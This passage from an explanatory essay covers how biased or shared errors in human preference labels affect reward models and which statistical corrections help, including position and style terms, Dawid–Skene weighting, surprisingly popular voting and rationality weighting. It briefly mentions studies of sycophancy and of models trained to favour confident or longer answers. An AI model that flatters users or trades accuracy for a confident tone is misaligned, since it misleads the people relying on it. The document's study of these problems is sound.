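*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a related method, a separate study in which paid raters judged answers deliberately altered in structure, jargon, length or sycophancy. Raters were told that submissions without a detailed justification would not be accepted, which may have made them more careful than usual. The results may therefore understate the bias in everyday labeling. Mixing planted pairs into ordinary work avoids this problem as long as raters don't recognize them.

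### How to spend 10,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgments and must choose between labeling 10,000 pairs once and labeling 2,000 pairs five times. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, either plan would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. As in the earlier example, assume that 80% of the pairs are ordinary and that raters are right on these 75% of the time. In the other 20%, the wrong answer sounds more confident, and raters are right 40% of the time.

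| | 10,000 pairs once | 2,000 pairs five times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 6,800 (68%) | About 1,560 (78%) |
| Equivalent independent judgments for estimating overall accuracy | 10,000 | About 7,350 |
| Shows how often raters disagree about a pair | No | Yes |
| Shows how often a rater contradicts herself | No | No |
| Shows that a confident tone misleads most raters | No | No |

Collecting five votes per pair instead of one produces cleaner labels, but far fewer of them for the same number of votes. The votes also contain less information about general patterns, because whatever makes a pair easy or misleading affects all five. A reward model that pools across pairs can average out random errors without repeated votes, so it usually benefits more from a wider variety of pairs.

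The five votes show where raters disagree, which single labels can't. But disagreement reflects both random error and differences between raters, and raters who agree may share a mistake. On pairs with a misleading tone, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. About half of those wrong majorities are four to one or unanimous, so a developer who keeps only clear verdicts will keep those mistakes.

Shared errors can limit how much repeated votes improve accuracy, as Jain and colleagues' results show. Their individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If the raters had erred independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right only 80.6% of the time, evidently because some sentences misled most raters.

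Research on training data mostly favors spreading judgments widely. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove that labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer repeatedly, provided raters are accurate enough, and their experiments with image labels support this. They also show how to assess raters without repeated labels, by comparing each person's labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels. This can identify careless raters, but when most raters make the same mistake, the few who avoid it will look unreliable.

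Riley and colleagues likewise found that rating each translated document once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In all 15 comparisons in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading the budget across more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. Across the paper's three datasets, the first additional vote on an item improved predictions about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second.

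Repeated votes are more useful for evaluation than for training. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. Evaluation has to measure a difference between models despite variation among people, whereas training needs examples of many kinds of answers. But more examples don't always help training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set brought almost no improvement.

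A developer who does want five votes per item can stop collecting them once three raters agree, since the remaining votes can't change the result. With the accuracies assumed here, the same 2,000 majority labels would take about 7,660 judgments instead of 10,000. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) saved more by predicting which votes would go against the majority. On image data, they avoided over 35% of repeated labels while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. Neither method removes the mistakes that most raters share, because both aim to keep the majority verdict.

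A better plan for training a reward model might be to label 9,000 pairs once and use the other 1,000 judgments for the 600 repeats and 400 planted pairs described above. Having 10% fewer ordinary labels would increase the standard errors of general estimates by only about 5%, and the developer would learn how often raters contradict themselves and how strongly a confident tone misleads them.

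## Statistical correction of data already collected

After collecting labels, a developer can still change how raters' choices are converted into scores. Most corrections either add a term for the suspected bias or give suspect labels less weight. A cruder option is to drop raters who contradict themselves. This changed many majority verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, but there was no evidence that the new verdicts were better.

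### A term for screen position

Sports statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, because teams win more often at home. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) describes how Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to include this kind of advantage. For two answers on a screen, the extended model is

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B) + \gamma x$$

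where *x* is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and γ is the advantage of being on the left. The developer estimates γ together with the scores, then leaves it out when scoring new answers.

In the earlier example of a push towards the left, the better answer's log-odds of being chosen were 1.30 on the left and −0.30 on the right. Its true lead is half the sum of these numbers, 0.50, and the push is half their difference, 0.80. The ordinary model estimated the lead at 0.43 when the order was balanced and at −0.15 when the better answer was on the left in only 10% of comparisons. With the position term, the estimate is 0.50 for both datasets, although the unbalanced one needs about three times as many labels for the same precision.

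The correction requires a record of where each answer appeared to the rater. It fails if the better answer was always on the left, because the data then show only the total of 1.30. A single γ also captures only the average effect. If half the raters lean left by 0.8 and the other half lean right by 0.8, γ is zero and the fitted lead stays at 0.43. The effect may also vary from pair to pair, for instance if raters rely on position only when two answers seem equally good.

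### Terms for length and formatting

LMSYS, the research group behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, applied the same idea to style. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), each language model has a score *s*, and the log-odds that model A's answer wins are

$$s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \text{normalized}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here *f* is the amount of a feature in each answer, such as its length in tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the total. Before normalization, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 differ by 0.33. The table shows the coefficients γ.

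| Feature | Formatting terms only | Length term only | All four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | | 0.267 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | | 0.031 |
| Headers | 0.044 | | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | | 0.019 |

With all four terms in the model, an answer that is one normalized unit longer wins about 56% of the time, all else being equal. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters when the model also includes length, so the estimated effect of one feature depends heavily on which others the developer includes.

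The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th on the leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena's later extension, *Sentiment Control*, also corrected for emoji and emotional tone, which lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7.

These terms can remove real quality along with bias. Suppose a well-informed reader values each unit of extra length at 0.15, because longer answers more often include a step the reader needs, and raters add another 0.10 for length alone. As with the confidence bonus, the votes show only the total, so the fitted coefficient is 0.25. Subtracting all of it removes the 0.10 of bias, but also penalizes a model that writes longer answers by removing the 0.15 of real quality.

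LMSYS acknowledges this problem. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Tone raises the same problem. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to make fun of them, and a harsh tone is part of a good answer to that request.

Adding a length term to a reward model does not by itself keep a preference for length out of the scores. A leaderboard gives each language model one score, so differences in length among that model's answers help reveal the effect of length. A reward model scores each answer from its text, so its scores can also depend on length. If the network adds 0.25 per unit of length to its scores and the coefficient of the separate length term drops by 0.25, every predicted choice stays the same. The developer therefore has to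 prevent the network from using length, or fix the coefficient using outside evidence such as planted pairs.

### Weighting raters by how often they agree

Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 for estimating raters' reliability without knowing the right answers. In a simple version, a program starts with the majority verdict on each item and calculates how often each rater matches it. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The original method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, but when raters choose between only two options, one number per rater is often enough.

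If a rater is right with probability *p*, her vote should have a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other way of combining the votes is more accurate on average, provided the raters err independently and the developer knows each *p*.

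With three raters and two equally common answers, we can find each *p* by hand. Let *a*₁₂ be the share of pairs on which raters 1 and 2 agree, and let *c*₁₂ = 2*a*₁₂ − 1. If errors are independent, *c*₁₂ equals (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1). Writing the same equation for the other two pairs of raters and solving gives

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The formula gives them reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, so the method can identify a careless rater from agreement alone.

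The correction goes wrong when raters share a mistake. Suppose Dina, now rested, looks up every claim and judges all 200 pairs correctly, while Joan and a colleague, Ravi, both trust a confident tone. On 75 pairs the wrong answer sounds more confident, and Joan and Ravi outvote Dina. Joan and Ravi each make five more mistakes alone, and all three raters agree on the remaining 115 pairs. Joan and Ravi agree with each other on 95% of pairs, and each agrees with Dina on 60%.

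| Rater | Pairs judged correctly | Estimated reliability | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 100% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Joan | 60% | 97% | 3.64 |
| Ravi | 60% | 97% | 3.64 |

The error comes from assuming that raters err independently. Two such raters who were each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% of pairs. Joan and Ravi agree on 95%, which under this assumption is possible only if both are nearly always right. The method therefore gives Dina's votes so little weight that the weighted verdict is correct on 62.5% of pairs, no better than a simple majority.

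A developer might respond to these estimates by dismissing Dina. Doing so would raise average agreement between raters from 72% to 95% but lower the share of correct labels from 73% to 60%.

High agreement therefore does not show that a dataset's labels are accurate. If two raters agree on 90% of pairs, exactly one of them is right on the remaining 10%. On the rest they are both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If the raters are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their accuracy could be either about 95% or about 5%, because reversing every judgment leaves agreement unchanged. Dawid and Skene's method selects the higher figure on the assumption that most raters are usually right, which is false for pairs with a misleading tone.

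Ai and colleagues used four language models in place of human raters to show how much shared error can remain after correction. They selected 13,886 multiple-choice questions on which at least two of the models picked the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2% of them. The best of the paper's own methods, which estimate reliability from patterns of agreement, raised this to 24.8%.

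Developers can also estimate reliability without relying on agreement. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This could have identified Dina as the best rater. But if the better model also sounds more confident, Joan would score well too.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

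Collecting more votes or weighting them better rarely recovers a correct answer that most raters reject. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that can. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

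The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two sides were about equally confident.

The same method could work for the Everest pair. Suppose 60% of raters choose the confident, wrong answer and predict that 80% of raters will do the same. The other 40% choose the correct answer but expect many raters to be swayed by the tone, so they predict that 67.5% will choose the confident one. The average prediction is then 75% for the confident answer (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5%) and 25% for the correct one. The method picks the correct answer because it got 40%, more than predicted.

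Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the best answer under two conditions. Raters must know how votes would split if each answer were true, without being certain which is true, and each answer must be more popular when it is true than when it is false. In this example, 60% of raters would choose the confident answer if water boiled at 70 °C on Everest, and 90% would if it boiled at 100 °C. Sensible predictions fall between the two figures. Because the true figure is 70 °C, the actual share settles at 60% with enough raters, which is below the average prediction.

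These conditions fail if informed raters don't foresee other people's mistakes. Suppose those who choose the correct answer think it obvious and predict that only 20% of raters will choose the confident one, while the others predict 65%, for an average prediction of 47%. Raters then choose the confident answer more often than predicted, and the method selects it even though it is wrong. This seems a real danger with tone, since people who don't notice its effect on their own judgment may not expect it to affect other people's.

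Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split and the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

The art prices show how a reasonable belief can become a shared error. Most works sell for less than $30,000, so a professional who is unsure has good reason to guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional correctly chose a price above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time because each vote counted the same background knowledge again. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to price a work above $30,000 from 50% to about 25%.

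Ai and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on preference data, but with language models as raters. They used 56,380 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose original preferences came from GPT-4. With the four strongest models, the method matched the original preference 72.25% of the time, compared with 72.21% for majority voting and 73.08% for Dawid and Skene's method. It beat majority voting in 15 of 16 combinations of four models, by up to about three percentage points, but did worse than majority voting in all 16 on multiple-choice questions.

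Ai and colleagues calculated the models' predictions of one another's answers from how often those answers coincided across the dataset, rather than asking the models for predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether raters who know the right answer can predict others' mistakes, which the method relies on in the Philadelphia example.

No published study appears to have asked human raters of chatbot answers to predict one another's choices. The closest recent work, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), uses a related scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum to train language models, not to correct preference labels. The rule scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the Everest example, the correct answer would score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and the confident one ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

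Surprisingly popular voting can't repair an existing dataset that lacks raters' predictions of how others would answer. A trial with human raters would need several raters per pair, each giving both a vote and a prediction. Ranking several answers requires even more information, though Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that collecting votes and predictions on only part of a ranking can still beat ordinary voting methods. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) still described two questions as open: when the approach recovers the true ranking, and how many responses it needs.

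### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Dawid and Skene's method gives each rater one reliability score, but even a good rater may fall for a particular trick. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore adjust the weight of each choice separately. They multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a rationality parameter, written here as λ:

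$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(r(A) - r(B))}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

*D* is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets how high *D* must be before the choice loses much of its influence, and *k* sets how abruptly that influence drops. When λ is near zero, the model treats the choice as almost a coin toss and learns little from it.

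Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If the judge gives each biased choice a *D* of 0.9 and the correct choice a *D* of 0.1, then with *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, each biased choice gets a λ of 0.018 and the correct one gets 0.982. At the start of training, the correct choice affects the scores about 18 times as strongly as the three biased ones combined. If the judge can't distinguish the biased choices from the correct one and gives all four the same *D*, the biased answer keeps its three-to-one lead.

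Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer in a fixed share of labels, then trained a language model with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed λ | Correct answers, variable λ |
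|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle row also shows how training enlarges a shared error. A quarter of the labels were correct, but the model trained with a fixed λ was almost never correct.

The trained model's gains depended on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. The model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%. The judge also had help from the researchers, who used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find and reverse cases where it was systematically backward.

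Each test pair contained one biased answer and one correct answer, so a judge that could spot the biased one could also have supplied the correct label. The experiment compared variable λ with fixed and random values, so it doesn't show how much the simulated human choices contributed beyond the judge's own opinion. With real preference data, the judge may share the raters' bias. The language-model judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* strongly favored structured answers, so similar judges might not flag a rater who did the same. Lowering λ also can't supply correct labels if every rater made the same mistake.

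### Random noise and systematic distortion

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared how different errors affect a system that learns to combine scores. Ten language-model judges each scored answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, and a small model learned to predict an overall score from the ten. The overall scores used for training came from a language model playing 14 different people, from a child to a chief executive, so the human raters were again simulated.

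Trained on clean data, the small model explained about 58% of the variation in the overall scores (R² = 0.58). The researchers then corrupted a growing share of its training scores. Random noise of about three points on a ten-point scale left R² above 0.50 when it affected 30% of the raters. Two systematic distortions, consistently high or low scores and a reluctance to use the ends of the scale, pushed R² below 0.40 when they affected 50% of the raters.

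These two results come from different levels of corruption, so they don't by themselves show how much worse systematic distortion is. R² also penalizes changes that would not matter in a pairwise comparison. A rater who adds two points to every score, or squeezes a 0–10 scale into 2–8, still prefers the same answers. The experiment didn't include a content-linked bias, such as extra points for confident answers, which would change the order.

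Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the ten judges' scores while leaving the overall scores intact. The learned model stayed fairly accurate, while a plain average of the judges lost up to 40% of its R². The learned model could correct the judges because it had sound overall scores to compare them with, which it lacked when the overall scores were wrong.

### What choices alone cannot separate

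*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this difficulty is general. The paper describes a person's behavior as the product of two hidden parts: a reward function, which represents what she values, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. Any reward function fits any behavior given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior we observed.

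Joan's choice of the confident Everest answer has at least four explanations.

| What Joan values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| True answers | She mistakes a confident tone for knowledge |
| Confident answers | She correctly picks what she values |
| Hesitant answers | She reliably picks the opposite of what she values |
| Nothing in particular | She clicks on confident answers out of habit |

All four explanations predict the same click on every similar pair, so more labels can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out even the third, which sounds absurd. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. The simplest explanations include the second and fourth, in which the person either makes no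 mistakes or has no values. The explanation most people would accept is probably more complicated, because it has to specify when and how strongly each bias operates.

For any policy that an AI system might follow, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and every correction to preference data needs some assumption to separate values from errors.

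| Correction | Assumption that separates value from error |
|---|---|
| Position term | An answer is no better for being on the left |
| Length and formatting terms | Style has no value of its own |
| Dawid and Skene's weights | Raters err independently and are usually right |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Raters can foresee how others would vote |
| Variable rationality | The judge can recognize a biased choice |

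Hardly anyone would dispute the first assumption, so a developer can correct for position with some confidence. The second is false whenever an extra paragraph or a clear heading helps the reader. The other three are factual claims about raters or judges, which a developer can check with planted pairs, much as Kao and colleagues calibrated their corrections on jars with known contents.

The right correction for the two poems about a goldfish depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. Giving less weight to an unreliable rater makes sense if raters supply evidence, but if raters have authority as members of the public, it takes influence away from people with unusual taste.
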